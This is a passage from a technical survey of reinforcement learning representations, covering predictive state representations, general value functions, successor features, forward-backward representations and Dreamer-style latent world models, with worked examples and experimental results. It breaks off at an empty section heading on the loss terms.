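The usual method for latent-state models is *expectation-maximization*. It starts from a guess at the model, computes the probability of each latent state at each step, refits the model to those probabilities, and repeats. Each round fits the data at least as well as the last, but the process can stop at a *local optimum*, a model that no small change improves although a very different model would fit better. Littman and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to symmetry, since the data initially provide no basis for deciding which latent state should play which role. A spectral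 method does not assign these roles, and it can compute each step directly, without an initial guess. With enough data and a suitable set of tests, it converges to a correct model.

That guarantee assumes unlimited data. Downey, Hefny and Gordon (2017) say in *Practical Learning of Predictive State Representations* that PSRs saw limited use because their results on many problems were underwhelming. Spectral learning minimises the error in the model's parameters rather than in its predictions. It fits the update rule to states in the training data, but a small error soon takes the running model to states outside that data, and its predictions get worse. The learned model can even give negative probabilities, as Jaeger's recipe did.

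Learning PSRs also took a lot of computation, because the matrices need a row for every test and a column for every history in the data, and both numbers grow with experience. Hamilton and colleagues reduced the computation by compressing the matrices with random projections. This works best when most entries are zero, as in PocMan, a partially observable version of Pac-Man, where only about 0.018% of the entries in an average column were nonzero. Their method could learn and plan in domains that had been too large for PSRs, including a problem in managing migratory birds.

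### Neural versions and recent theory

Downey and colleagues started with the spectral method and then improved the model by gradient descent, making many small changes to its parameters to reduce its prediction error. On real and synthetic data, this beat both the plain spectral method and an alternative that trains the update rule directly. They also pointed out that a PSR's update is a special kind of recurrent network, and that their training over several steps is the method people already use for such networks. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi (2026) recount in *Generative sequence modeling for infinite memory processes via predictive states* that another architecture from 2017, the predictive state recurrent neural network, combined the two approaches outright. These systems keep the PSR mainly as a training target, since the network's state has to predict features of future observations.

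Theorists have also asked when an agent can learn to act well with a PSR. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Dynamical Systems* (2022) shows that single observations are enough to serve as core tests if no latent state's list of observation probabilities is a weighted sum of the other states' lists. If there are more states than observations, the probabilities of longer tests can meet this condition instead. In the five-cell corridor, three observations are too few, but two-step tests are enough. The ten-state model never meets the condition, however long the tests, because a loaded and an unloaded agent in the same cell have identical lists. The two models have the same PSR, so the condition depends on the choice of latent states.

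*PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) gives an algorithm that, with high probability, learns a near-optimal policy. The amount of experience it needs grows only polynomially with the rank and the other measures of the problem's size.

Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi study prediction without actions. They prove that if a state is sufficient for predicting the next observation and can be updated from the new observation alone, it is sufficient for predicting the whole future. The probability clock shows why the second condition is needed. The chance of another a is about 0.4 both after one a, when the chance is about to fall, and after three, when it is about to jump, so a state that recorded only that rough figure could not be updated. Their analysis also suggests that learning is faster when the predictive state has fewer dimensions, even if the system has unlimited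 memory.

A state that predicts everything may be larger than a task requires. *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives* (2026) trains features to predict only whether the agent will complete a formally specified task. It proves that these features, together with the environment's state, are enough to find the best policy if each stage of the task has a different probability of success. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still aims to capture all future outcomes, so that an agent can reuse its skills in new tasks.

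### How grounded is a predictive state?

Littman and colleagues describe PSRs as "grounded in data". This fits a state made of explicit core tests, because each number is the probability that a test the agent could run will succeed. But a single trial shows only success or failure, so checking a probability of 1/3 takes many trials from the same history, and a long history may never recur. The agent therefore has to pool histories that it treats as equivalent, and it relies on its model to identify them.

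The weights are less directly connected to experience. In the rule for "left, travel", the weight of −1 on "left, loading" is not a probability. An agent can check this weight only through the predictions it helps to produce, as with the transition probabilities of a POMDP. But for a given minimal set of core tests, the probabilities of observable events determine the weights uniquely, whereas POMDPs with different parameters can produce the same probabilities, as the five-state and ten-state corridor models do.

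Spectral learning makes the state more abstract. Hamilton and colleagues show that the learned state is a predictive state multiplied by some invertible matrix, which cancels out of every prediction. An entry in the learned vector therefore need not be the probability of any test. Weighted sums of the entries still give the test probabilities, but the same is true of a belief state. Wieck-Sosa and Shalizi partly remedy this by proving that, under certain conditions, the expected values of $2p+1$ randomly chosen features of the next few observations are enough to identify a predictive state with $p$ dimensions. These values give researchers fixed coordinates for comparing models, although researchers would be unlikely to choose random features as experiments.

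The stronger argument for calling PSRs grounded is that future observations could reveal every distinction a minimal PSR makes. The worn-out gripper would not mislead an agent with the corridor's PSR, but only because that agent has no belief about the load.

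## General value functions as knowledge

Each test in a PSR lists its actions and observations step by step, but people rarely need predictions that exact. A driver approaching a wall wants to know roughly how much time is left, not whether the car will hit it on step 37. A *general value function* (GVF) is better suited to this kind of prediction. It predicts the discounted sum of future values of any signal the designer chooses under a policy, just as an ordinary value function does for reward.

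### The question and the answer

The question in a GVF has three main parts. The policy $\pi$ is the behaviour the question asks about. The *cumulant* $c$ is the signal to add up. The discount $\gamma$ sets how far ahead the prediction looks, and it can change from step to step. A discount of 0 ends the prediction. Together they define the quantity to predict:

$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[c_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}c_{t+2} + \gamma_{t+1}\gamma_{t+2}c_{t+3} + \cdots \mid S_t = s\big]$$

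Sutton and colleagues also allow a final value, which is added to the sum when the prediction ends. In a game, a final value of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss gives a prediction of who is likely to win. If the cumulant is 1 per move and there is no final value, the prediction is the expected number of moves left in the game.

The question "How long until I touch a wall if I drive forward?" becomes:

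- **Policy:** drive forward at every step.
- **Cumulant:** 1 at every step.
- **Discount:** 1 until the touch sensor fires, then 0.

A robot three steps from the wall should predict 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. If the cumulant were the power its motors use, with the same policy and discount, the robot would predict how much energy the drive will take.

A PSR would need a separate test for each possible distance, such as "forward, no touch, forward, touch" for a wall two steps away. The GVF replaces these tests with a single number but loses some detail. A prediction of 10 steps could mean that the wall is certainly 10 steps away, or that it is equally likely to be 1 or 19 steps away.

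*Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (White, 2017) lets the discount depend on the whole transition. This can express questions that a discount based only on the current state cannot. For example, a simulated taxi without a touch sensor can predict its chance of hitting a wall, because the prediction can end whenever the taxi tries to move and stays where it was.

The answer is the agent's learned estimate of $v$, usually a weighted sum of *features*, which are numbers computed from its sensor readings. Sutton and colleagues define an answer's accuracy as how closely it matches the true value function. The agent never sees that function, but it can follow the policy and compare its estimate with what happens.

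It can also learn before it reaches the wall. *Temporal-difference learning* compares each estimate with the next cumulant plus the estimate one step later:

$$\delta = c_{t+1} + \gamma_{t+1}\hat v(s_{t+1}) - \hat v(s_t)$$

The agent then moves its old estimate a fraction of the way towards the new target. Suppose a robot estimates that it is 40 steps from a wall. It drives forward one step and now estimates that it is 34 steps away. The target is 1 + 34 = 35, so the error is 35 − 40 = −5. With a step size of 0.3, the old estimate becomes 40 − 0.3 × 5 = 38.5.

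Here the robot has corrected one estimate with another. The last step ties the estimates to the world, when the robot touches the wall and the discount drops to 0. If its estimate just before contact was 4, the target is now exactly 1, and the estimate falls to 3.1. Over many drives, such corrections spread to estimates made farther from the wall.

### Experiments on a robot

A robot can follow only one policy at a time, but it may need to answer questions about thousands of them. *Off-policy learning* lets it learn about one policy while following another, by using the stretches of experience where its actions match those the first policy would take. Horde, a system built by Sutton and colleagues, has a small learner called a demon for each question, and all the demons learn in parallel from the same experience.

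Horde ran on the Critterbot, a small wheeled robot built to withstand hours of driving into walls. One demon predicted the time to an obstacle much as above, except that its prediction ended when a proximity reading passed a threshold. Another predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning. It learned to predict this accurately on carpet, then adjusted when the experimenters held the robot in the air and again when they put it on a wooden floor.

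Demons can also learn behaviours. While the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, eight demons each learned to maximise a different sensor reading, and all eight came close to the best possible performance. Learning one such behaviour by practising it took about 25,000 steps, so learning all eight in turn would have taken about 200,000. In another run, a demon trained on data from about 8.5 hours of random wandering could turn the robot towards a lamp and drive it there.

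*Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot* (Modayil, White and Sutton, 2011) tested how many predictions the Critterbot could learn at once. Psychologists use "nexting" to describe how people and animals constantly predict what they will sense next. The robot had 53 sensors that measured quantities such as light, distance, acceleration and motor temperature. It followed the walls of a pen two metres across, completing a lap about every 40 seconds.

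The robot learned 2,160 predictions about its sensors and features, over time scales of 0.1, 0.5, 2 and 8 seconds, all using the same 6,065 features. It updated every prediction ten times a second, and each update took a laptop 55 of the 100 milliseconds available. Most of the learning took place in the first 30 minutes. With experience, the prediction for one light sensor rose before the robot reached a lamp and fell before the robot had passed it.

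Modayil and colleagues measured accuracy by comparing the robot's error with the error of the best possible weights for those features, which they computed afterwards from the full record of more than three hours. By the end, the robot's error on the light sensor was almost as low as the error of the best weights. This shows that the learning rule worked well, but even the best weights left some error, which only better features could remove.

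These predictions all concerned the wall-following policy. In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2018) asked 795 questions about five policies that the robot was not following, such as driving forward or turning clockwise without stopping. Over 7.3 hours, they interrupted its random behaviour every few seconds to run one of the five policies and check the predictions. The average error ended below that of always guessing the mean, and the paper describes the share of variation explained as substantial.

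The robot spent half its time on these checks, so White and colleagues developed an estimate of learning progress that needs no interruptions. They used it while the robot learned about a thousand policies in real time. The estimate measures error relative to the best the agent's features allow, so an agent with poor features can reach zero error and still make inaccurate predictions.

### From touch to floor plans

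In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, Ring (2021) uses a thought experiment to try to get from predictions about light and motor current to knowledge about rooms. He imagines a round robot with a camera and a touch-sensitive finger. The robot can roll forward or backward, turn 30 degrees either way, or extend its finger. It doesn't initially know what its signals mean, and even the camera's pixels arrive in scrambled order. Ring then adds predictions in twelve layers, all of which ultimately concern the touch sensor.

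| Layer | What the robot predicts or computes | Everyday counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whether it will feel a touch if it extends its finger | Something in front |
| 2 | What the layer 1 prediction will be after one turn | Something slightly to the side |
| 3 | The same after more turns, up to a full circle | A touch map in 12 directions |
| 4 | Whether it can turn on the spot until it can touch something | Something within reach |
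| 5 | How many steps forward until something is within reach | Distance ahead |
| 6 | The same distance after each number of turns | A distance map in 12 directions |
| 7 | How far it can roll with something close at its side | A wall alongside |
| 8 | How many steps to a position beside a wall | Distance to a wall |
| 9 | How many steps forward to a wall, in 12 directions | A map of the surrounding walls |
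| 10 | Combinations of the wall distances | Rooms, hallways and room sizes |
| 11 | Whether a room is close ahead and obstacles are close on both sides | A doorway |
| 12 | Which rooms it can reach from which others | Floor plans and houses |

One of the three ways the layers connect is that a prediction can be the target of another prediction. The layer 2 question, for example, is "If I turn left, what will my touch prediction be?" The robot can check its answer by turning left and extending its finger.

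An agent can also use a prediction as a goal. In layer 4 the robot learns to turn until its touch prediction is high. This gives it an *option*, a behaviour with its own conditions for starting and stopping, which can serve as the policy in later questions. Ring suggests that a household robot could likewise learn to go where its predicted chance of recharging successfully is high.

Finally, the robot's predictions serve as inputs, because its state at each step consists of its sensor readings and all its predictions from the previous step. This gives it a memory of things outside the camera's 30-degree view. When the robot turns right, away from a wall, the prediction that something is in front becomes a prediction that something is one turn to the left. If an obstacle ends up behind the robot, its map keeps showing the obstacle until the robot faces that way again.

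Ring says that the touch map is still much like a PSR. From layer 4 on, the predictions differ from a PSR's because they no longer specify a number of steps. By layer 7, a "wall" is anything the robot can roll alongside for some time while keeping it within easy reach. A round obstacle doesn't fit this definition, so it appears on the layer 6 map but not on the layer 9 map.

The thought experiment makes a good case that GVFs can express spatial knowledge. It doesn't show that a robot would acquire that knowledge, because Ring assumes a perfect learning method and as much experience as each layer needs. He also chose by hand every question and the rules that combine predictions into "room" and "doorway".

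### Accurate predictions that are no use

In a real robot, mistakes in one layer can cause mistakes in the next. Kearney, Koop and Pilarski (2020), in *What's a good prediction?*, built Ring's first two layers in Minecraft, where an agent moved around a square, walled pen. They trained one version of the touch prediction with features computed from the agent's observations. They trained a second version with a single feature that was always on, so it could predict a touch only after the agent had felt one.

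The useless version had the lower error. Kearney and colleagues then trained predictions of touch to the left and right, built on each version and this time using adequate features. The two sets of predictions had similar errors, but the set built on the useless version was badly wrong. It predicted a wall on the right before the agent had turned far enough for one to be there, and a wall on the left while the agent was turning away.

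The choice of error measure explains part of this result. Kearney and colleagues used a measure of learning progress similar to White and colleagues' measure, and a learner with one constant feature has very little to learn. Comparing predictions with what later happens is a stricter check, but it also favoured the wrong prediction in Kearney and Pilarski's robotic-arm example. A perfect answer to a GVF's question would have the lowest average squared error on this check, so the problem arises when choosing between imperfect answers, which are the only kind a robot has.

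Kearney and colleagues propose also examining how the agent learns. Their method gives each feature its own step size, which shrinks as the feature's weight settles. A feature with a large weight and a small step size is probably relevant to the prediction. In Minecraft, dividing the weight by the step size distinguished the good touch prediction from the useless one, which step sizes alone did not do.

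This check is promising, but the comparison here was easy because one version had no informative features at all. The check also measures whether features suit a prediction, not whether the prediction is useful to the agent. For example, an agent could have excellent features for predicting a flashing lamp that is irrelevant to everything the agent does.

### Objects, other minds and general facts

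Ring's wider hypothesis is that all knowledge reduces to predictions about one's own sensations and actions. Kearney and Oxton dispute this in *Making Meaning*. They argue that a GVF averages over all the agent's experience in a given state, so it can predict what similar walls do but cannot identify a wall as the same one the agent bumped into 10 steps ago and 100 steps ago.

Some questions depend on which wall the robot is facing. If the robot scratches a wall, leaves the room and returns, it can expect to find the scratch on that wall and not on another that looked just like it. A GVF can express a prediction about the scratch, but the agent's state must keep track of where the marked wall is. Ring's maps do this to a small extent. Kearney and Oxton similarly suggest that an agent might do it by building models that relate many predictions to one another, so that it can compare one situation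 with another.

Knowledge of other people's minds is harder to express as predictions. Ring interprets the claim that most people like ice cream as a prediction that someone who gets some will seem happier. But a polite guest may smile at a dessert they dislike. Further predictions, such as whether the guest will ask for more or order the same thing next week, would expose most pretence. A feeling that never affected behaviour would be in the same position as the load in the corridor. The formal definition lets the cumulant be any function of the environment's state, including the load or the guest's mood, but an agent can learn the answer only if its sensors carry some trace of the signal.

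For general facts, Ring starts with statements that visitors to the CYC database's website were asked to confirm, such as "Most canes are heavier than most bed pillows." People can answer by imagining lifting each object. An agent that predicts effort well could do something similar, because the same learned parameters apply to any cane it sees. However, a GVF gives a number for one situation, and "most" refers to many objects that are not present, so the agent needs another mechanism to call up examples and compare them. Ring thinks predictions might eventually cover mathematics and ancient Rome too, but he offers no construction for either.

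### Who chooses the questions

GVFs fit Sutton's verification principle, but people still have to choose the questions. Kearney and Pilarski note that in working applications such as bionic limbs and laser welding, engineers specified by hand what to predict. Combining sensors, policies and time scales easily yields millions of questions, most of them useless, and Ring calls choosing among them an open problem.

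Sutton's current proposal is the OaK ("options and knowledge") architecture, which he presented in the talk *The OaK Architecture* (Amii, 2025). An abstract published by MIT CSAIL describes a five-step cycle in which the agent creates a new feature, sets itself the subproblem of attaining it, learns to solve the subproblem, learns a model of what the solution leads to, and plans with that model.

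For the Critterbot, the feature might be a very bright light reading. The subproblem would be to reach the lamp, and the solution would be an option that drives the robot there. The model would predict where the robot ends up and what it gains or loses on the way. Sutton and colleagues had suggested in 2011 that GVFs could represent such models. In OaK, many of the questions therefore come from the agent's features, and each new option allows more questions. Since the agent can build new features from existing ones, the cycle can in principle continue to higher levels, much as Ring's layers do, without a person choosing each step.

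The agent also has to limit the number of questions. According to the blogger galtay's notes on the talk, the agent ranks its features, creates subproblems only for the highest-ranked ones, and records how useful everything has been. In a later lecture, reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton said that designers can build in domain knowledge, but that an agent must also be able to become more complex while it runs.

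*Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* also aims to avoid specifying subtasks by hand. Its method favours options that depend only on local information, because an agent can reuse them in more places. Short options apply in many situations, but the agent has to learn more about when to start each one.

OaK gives a plausible answer to who should choose the questions, but it depends on a reliable way to judge usefulness, and the Minecraft experiment shows how easily a standard measure can lead to the wrong choice of prediction. Which questions are useful also depends on the agent's goal. A Critterbot rewarded only for recharging would have good reason to keep predictions about the route to its charger, but little reason to learn the rest of the building until someone gave it a different goal. *Successor features*, a family of GVFs whose cumulants are the agent's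 own features, address this problem by letting an agent reuse its predictions when the reward changes.

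## Successor representations and successor features

An ordinary value function gives each state a single number that combines where the agent will go from there with the reward it will receive. If the reward changes, the agent has to relearn all the numbers, even though its surroundings are the same. *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning* (Dayan, 1993) introduced the *successor representation*, which describes where the agent will go separately from the reward. For each state, it lists how often the agent can expect to visit every state from then on, with later visits counting for less. Dayan wanted agents to generalise better, and reasoned that states leading to similar places should have similar descriptions.

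### Expected visits in a three-state chain

Suppose the agent can see its state and follows a fixed policy. Let $P$ be the table of probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under that policy, and let $r$ list the reward for being in each state. The values of all the states are then

$$V = r + \gamma P r + \gamma^2 P^2 r + \cdots = (I + \gamma P + \gamma^2 P^2 + \cdots)\,r$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As *Reward Bases* points out, the part in brackets does not contain the reward, so the agent can store it separately as a matrix $M$. Multiplying the series by $(I - \gamma P)$ cancels every term except $I$, which gives

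$$M = (I - \gamma P)^{-1}, \qquad V = Mr$$

The entry $M(s,s')$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ starting from $s$, counting the current step if $s = s'$. It is a general value function whose cumulant is 1 in $s'$ and 0 elsewhere.

Take three rooms in a row. The agent always moves from A to B and from B to C, and then stays in C. With a discount factor of 0.5, the successor representation is:

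| Starting from | Visits to A | Visits to B | Visits to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

From A, for example, the agent reaches C after two steps and stays there, so its discounted visits to C sum to 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + … = 0.5.

If the reward is 1 per step in C and 0 in the other rooms, the values of A, B and C are 0.5, 1 and 2. Now suppose the reward changes to 3 in B and −1 in C. The value of A becomes 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, and the values of B and C become 2 and −2. The agent gets the new values by multiplying the same table by the new rewards, without revisiting any room.

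A change in the transitions is harder to deal with. Suppose the door from B to C jams, so an agent in B stays there. The correct rows are now (1, 1, 0) for A and (0, 2, 0) for B. Only one door has changed, but the old row for A is wrong too, because it summarises everything that happens after A.

An agent can learn $M$ by temporal-difference learning, since each row equals one visit to the present state plus the discounted row of the next state. If the agent starts in B a few times, it will find that it is stuck and correct the row for B, but it will not correct the row for A until it starts from A again. Until then, with the original reward in C, it will give A a value of 0.5 when the correct value is 0. An agent that stored $P$ instead would change one row and recompute the values, but this takes more computation at each decision.

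### Do people store expected visits?

In 2017, Momennejad and colleagues tested whether people show the same difference between changed rewards and changed transitions. Their 58 participants played 20 short games, in which they watched three-step sequences that led to different rewards and learned which starting point was better. The experimenters then swapped either the final rewards or the links between the second and third steps. They showed participants only those later steps, much like placing the agent in B, and asked again which starting point was better. Both swaps changed the values of the starting points equally.

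Participants adjusted their preferences more after a change in rewards than after a change in transitions (t(57) = 2.89, p < 0.01). But they adjusted far more after a change in transitions than in control games where nothing had changed (t(57) = 9.05, p < 0.001), which a successor representation alone cannot explain. They also took longer to answer after a change in transitions. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine a successor representation with step-by-step planning.

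People might simply learn new rewards faster than new transitions. A second experiment tested this by putting a new reward in a place participants had had no reason to visit. They had to learn only a reward, but someone with a successor representation would still undervalue the route there, because the expected number of visits to that place is close to zero. Participants adjusted less in this case too, which supports the successor representation.

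A larger study found a different result on that last point. Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, gave a similar task with ten states to 520 people. Their main test of the theory used 130 low-risk drinkers who searched a virtual apartment for cash. These participants adapted well when the rewards changed, but when the transitions changed, they switched paths no more often than in the control condition (p = 0.855). Yet they adapted to rewards in previously neglected places about as well as to other new rewards.

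Musial and colleagues suggest that participants stored the visits they would expect if they chose at random, which gives every reachable place some weight. A planner that learns transitions slowly could produce much the same choices, and it fitted the data only slightly worse. Response times are evidence against the planner, since participants answered faster after a transition change (529 milliseconds) than after a reward change (576). But the 2017 study found the reverse, so response times do not yet support a clear conclusion. The evidence that people are worse at adapting to changed transitions is stronger than the evidence for any particular explanation.

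### Successor features

A table of visits to every state is impractical for a robot with a camera, which may never see exactly the same image twice. In *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) therefore add up features instead of visits. They assume that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features, $r = \phi \cdot w$. The features $\phi$ might record whether the agent has just picked up food or water, and the weights $w$ give how much each is currently worth.

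The *successor features* $\psi^\pi(s,a)$ are the expected discounted totals of those features if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows policy $\pi$. The *action value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$, which is the return the agent can expect from the same behaviour, is then

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \psi^\pi(s,a)\cdot w$$

If there is one feature for each state, this is the successor representation again.

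New weights immediately give the value of an old policy under the new reward, but the agent also needs a good new policy. In *generalized policy improvement*, the agent looks at each available action, works out how well each of its old policies would do after that action, and takes the action with the highest result:

$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \max_i \psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)\cdot w$$

For example, a robot at a junction can turn left, or turn right and choose one of three doors. The table gives the amounts of food and water it would collect, discounted back to the junction.

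| Route | Food | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 4 | 0 |
| Right, first door | 3.5 | 0 |
| Right, second door | 0 | 3 |
| Right, third door | 3 | 2.5 |

The robot has learned one policy for food alone and another for water alone. Under the food policy, it turns left, or takes the first door if it is already at the doors. Under the water policy, it turns right and takes the second door.

Suppose water is now worth twice as much as food. From the junction, turning left is worth 4 and following the water policy to the right is worth 6, so the robot turns right. It then compares the three doors and takes the third, which is worth 3 + 2 × 2.5 = 8, more than either of its old policies would have earned.

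If food and water are worth the same, the method fails to find the best route. The third door is again the best choice, worth 5.5. But at the junction, the robot values a right turn only by what its old policies would collect afterward, which is 3.5 or 3. It therefore turns left for 4 and never reaches the doors.

Barreto and colleagues prove that the new policy is at least as good as every old one, from every state, if the action values are exact. If the values are off by up to $\varepsilon$, the new policy may fall short of the best old one by up to $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. A second theorem limits the shortfall from the best possible policy. If the old policies were optimal for their own weights, the shortfall is at most

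$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\Big(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \varepsilon\Big)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the largest size of the feature vector and the minimum is the distance from the new weights to the nearest ones the agent has already solved. Both results require the transitions to stay the same, and the second also requires the features to express the reward. The guarantees can be weak in practice. With a discount factor of 0.95, an error of 0.1 in the values allows a loss of 4, which is most of the 5.39 that the best corridor policy earns.

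In one experiment, an agent crossed four rooms while picking up or avoiding three kinds of object. The rewards for the objects changed every 20,000 steps, creating a sequence of 250 tasks. Agents with successor features collected more than twice as much reward as a method that reused old policies differently, and that method collected about twice as much as ordinary learning.

In a second experiment, a simulated arm trained to reach four targets also improved at reaching eight others. However, its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already supplied what it needed to describe the new tasks.

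Barreto and colleagues also suggest that successor features could help decide which predictions an agent should learn, because the useful features are those that help predict reward. This gives the agent a clear standard, but only for the rewards it has met so far.

### Forward-backward representations

In *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, Touati and Ollivier (2021) tried to avoid choosing features or tasks in advance. Their method starts from the *successor measure*, which extends the successor representation to continuous spaces by giving the expected discounted time the agent will spend in any region.

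A *forward-backward representation* compresses the successor measures of all policies, which would be far too much to store separately, into two learned functions that each output a $d$-dimensional vector. The forward vector $F(s,a,z)$ describes where the agent will go after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy labelled $z$. The backward vector $B(s',a')$ describes how the destination $(s',a')$ can be reached. The dot product of the two vectors gives the expected discounted visits to that destination, relative to how common it is in the training data.

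The label $z$ is also a list of $d$ numbers, and it defines the policy:

$$\pi_z(s) = \arg\max_a F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

When given a new reward function, the agent multiplies $B$ by the reward at each point in its data and averages the products. This average is a label $z_r$, and the agent follows the policy with that label.

This works because $F(s,a,z_r)\cdot z_r$ sums the expected visits to each destination, weighted by the reward there, and so equals the action value of the policy $\pi_{z_r}$. By definition, this policy always takes the action with the highest value, so its action values satisfy the Bellman optimality equation. Touati and Ollivier prove that this gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward if the two functions are exact.

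The agent reaches a place by using that place's $B$ vector as its label. It can subtract the vectors of places to avoid, or add the vectors of two targets to go to the nearer one. In a version of the video game Ms. Pacman, an agent that saw only the screen learned to reach positions throughout the maze. With enough dimensions, it matched an agent trained specifically to reach targets. In a simple maze, however, an agent with only 25 dimensions often stopped right next to its goal because the compression had blurred the reward.

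### Recent results on new rewards

Researchers now often call such systems *behavior foundation models*. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines one as a model that gives near-optimal policies for any reward in an environment with little or no further computation. Existing systems do not achieve this for every reward. In *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?*, Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove that an exact forward-backward representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs. The ten-state corridor would need 20, and a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With fewer dimensions, the errors in value are arbitrarily large for some rewards, though these may not be rewards anyone wants to use.

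Training is also difficult because the policies depend on $F$, which has to predict the results of those same policies. Zheng and colleagues found that the method had not converged after 100,000 training steps, even in an environment with only three states. They proposed a simpler version that learns the successor measure of only the policy that produced the data, then improves on that policy once for each new reward.

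The comparison covered the two versions and five other methods in ten domains, without retraining for the new rewards. The simpler version raised the score of a simulated four-legged robot from 246 to 645. It slightly lowered the score of a two-legged walker, from 400 to 379, while another method reached 619. On a task with a robot arm and a cube, it scored 3, while the best method scored 30. The simpler version is a strong method, with the best or close to the best score in five domains, but no single method worked well in all ten.

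The amount and variety of training data also matter, because a reward specified later cannot make up for parts of the environment the agent never explored. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that forward-backward methods outperformed those based on successor features across a wider range of settings, but that performance dropped when training data were scarce and lacked variety.

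### How separate are world and reward?

For a fixed policy, the separation is exact, because $M$ does not contain the reward. But the agent usually learned that policy to earn some earlier reward. The robot at the junction overlooked the third door because neither of its earlier goals had given it a reason to use that door. A transition kernel avoids this problem because it gives the result of each action regardless of what the agent does next. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows et al., 2026) proves that an agent with accurate values for enough different rewards carries the same information as the kernel.

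Forward-backward training covers many policies, each with a label that stands for a reward, and it has to draw these labels from some distribution. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore calls the method "pseudo reward-free". The distribution matters because a compressed model cannot serve all rewards equally well. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) argues that designers who know which tasks are likely should choose features for those tasks, and that forward-backward features are not necessarily the best ones.

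The features also limit which goals a designer can set. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the agent's policy for a new reward is optimal if the reward is a weighted sum of the learned features. For other rewards, the policy can fail badly. Suppose the corridor agent has one feature for each of the five cells and none for its load. A designer who wants deliveries can only reward the agent for being in certain cells. If the reward is 1 per step in either end cell, the best policy is to walk to one end and keep pushing against the wall. The agent calculates the value of this policy as 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, but the policy delivers at most one item.

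A feature for "at the right end with a load" would let the designer reward deliveries, but the agent would have to compute the feature from its history. The limit is less visible with forward-backward representations, because the agent accepts any reward function but ignores any part of it unrelated to $B$.

Some goals are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) gives a case where the best policy chooses actions uniformly at random, and the standard method may not find that policy for any reward. The paper's variant can represent a wider range of policies, so it can handle such goals.

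The agent must also know the new reward in full. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* points out that an agent with only an estimate pursues the highest estimated reward without exploring to check whether the estimate is right.

Because the choice of features matters so much, researchers have tried many ways to learn them. *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) lists several, including models that predict their own next internal state and autoencoders, networks that compress an observation and then try to reconstruct it. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction is a Strong Baseline For Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) found that predicting the next internal state can compete with the more complex successor-measure methods if an extra training term keeps the features from all becoming alike.

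## Latent-state models trained by reconstructing observations

An autoencoder can supply an agent's state as well as its features. The corridor's designer could write down ten states, a transition kernel and an observation function, but a robot that sees only camera images has no such list, and its designers may not know what to put on it. They can instead train three networks together. An encoder turns what the robot has seen into a vector, which serves as the latent state. A decoder is trained to reconstruct the image from that vector, and a dynamics network is trained to predict how the vector will change when the robot acts. The data don't specify the vector's values, so the encoder learns values that help the other two networks do this.

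Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018) used this approach to build an agent called PlaNet in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*. They treated its tasks as POMDPs because a single image rarely shows everything that matters. A still image of a swinging pole shows its angle but not its speed, and in one task a cart can move out of the camera's view. PlaNet's architecture, the *recurrent state-space model*, later became the core of the agent Dreamer.

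### The recurrent state-space model

The model's state has two parts. The *deterministic memory* $h_t$ is a vector that a recurrent network computes from the past. The *stochastic latent* $z_t$ is a sample from a probability distribution. Hafner and colleagues found that PlaNet needed both. A purely deterministic model cannot represent several possible futures, and a planner easily exploits its mistakes. A purely stochastic model has trouble retaining information for long, because the information has to survive a new random draw at every step.

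Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe the third generation of Dreamer, known as DreamerV3. At each time step, its world model does the following:

1. It updates the memory from the previous memory, latent and action: $h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. It predicts the new latent before seeing the new image. This prediction is the *prior*, $p(z_t \mid h_t)$.
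3. The encoder combines the memory with the image $o_t$ to give the *posterior*, $q(z_t \mid h_t, o_t)$, and the model draws $z_t$ from it.
4. From $h_t$ and $z_t$ together, the decoder redraws the image, a *reward head* predicts the reward, and a *continue head* predicts whether the episode goes on.

The prior and posterior correspond to the prediction and update steps of a belief state. In the corridor, Bayes' rule gave the exact posterior from the prior. Here a network learns to output an approximate posterior directly. In *World Models*, Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) therefore call such a latent "belief-like" when the agent cannot see the full state.

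According to *MuDreamer* (2024), the first Dreamer used Gaussian latents, which are lists of continuous numbers, and DreamerV2 replaced them with categorical ones. A categorical latent is a set of variables that each take one of a fixed number of codes. For the corridor, a single variable with three codes, one for each sensor reading, would be enough to reconstruct every observation. The memory could then record which end the agent visited last, and so whether the agent is loaded.

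### The loss, term by term

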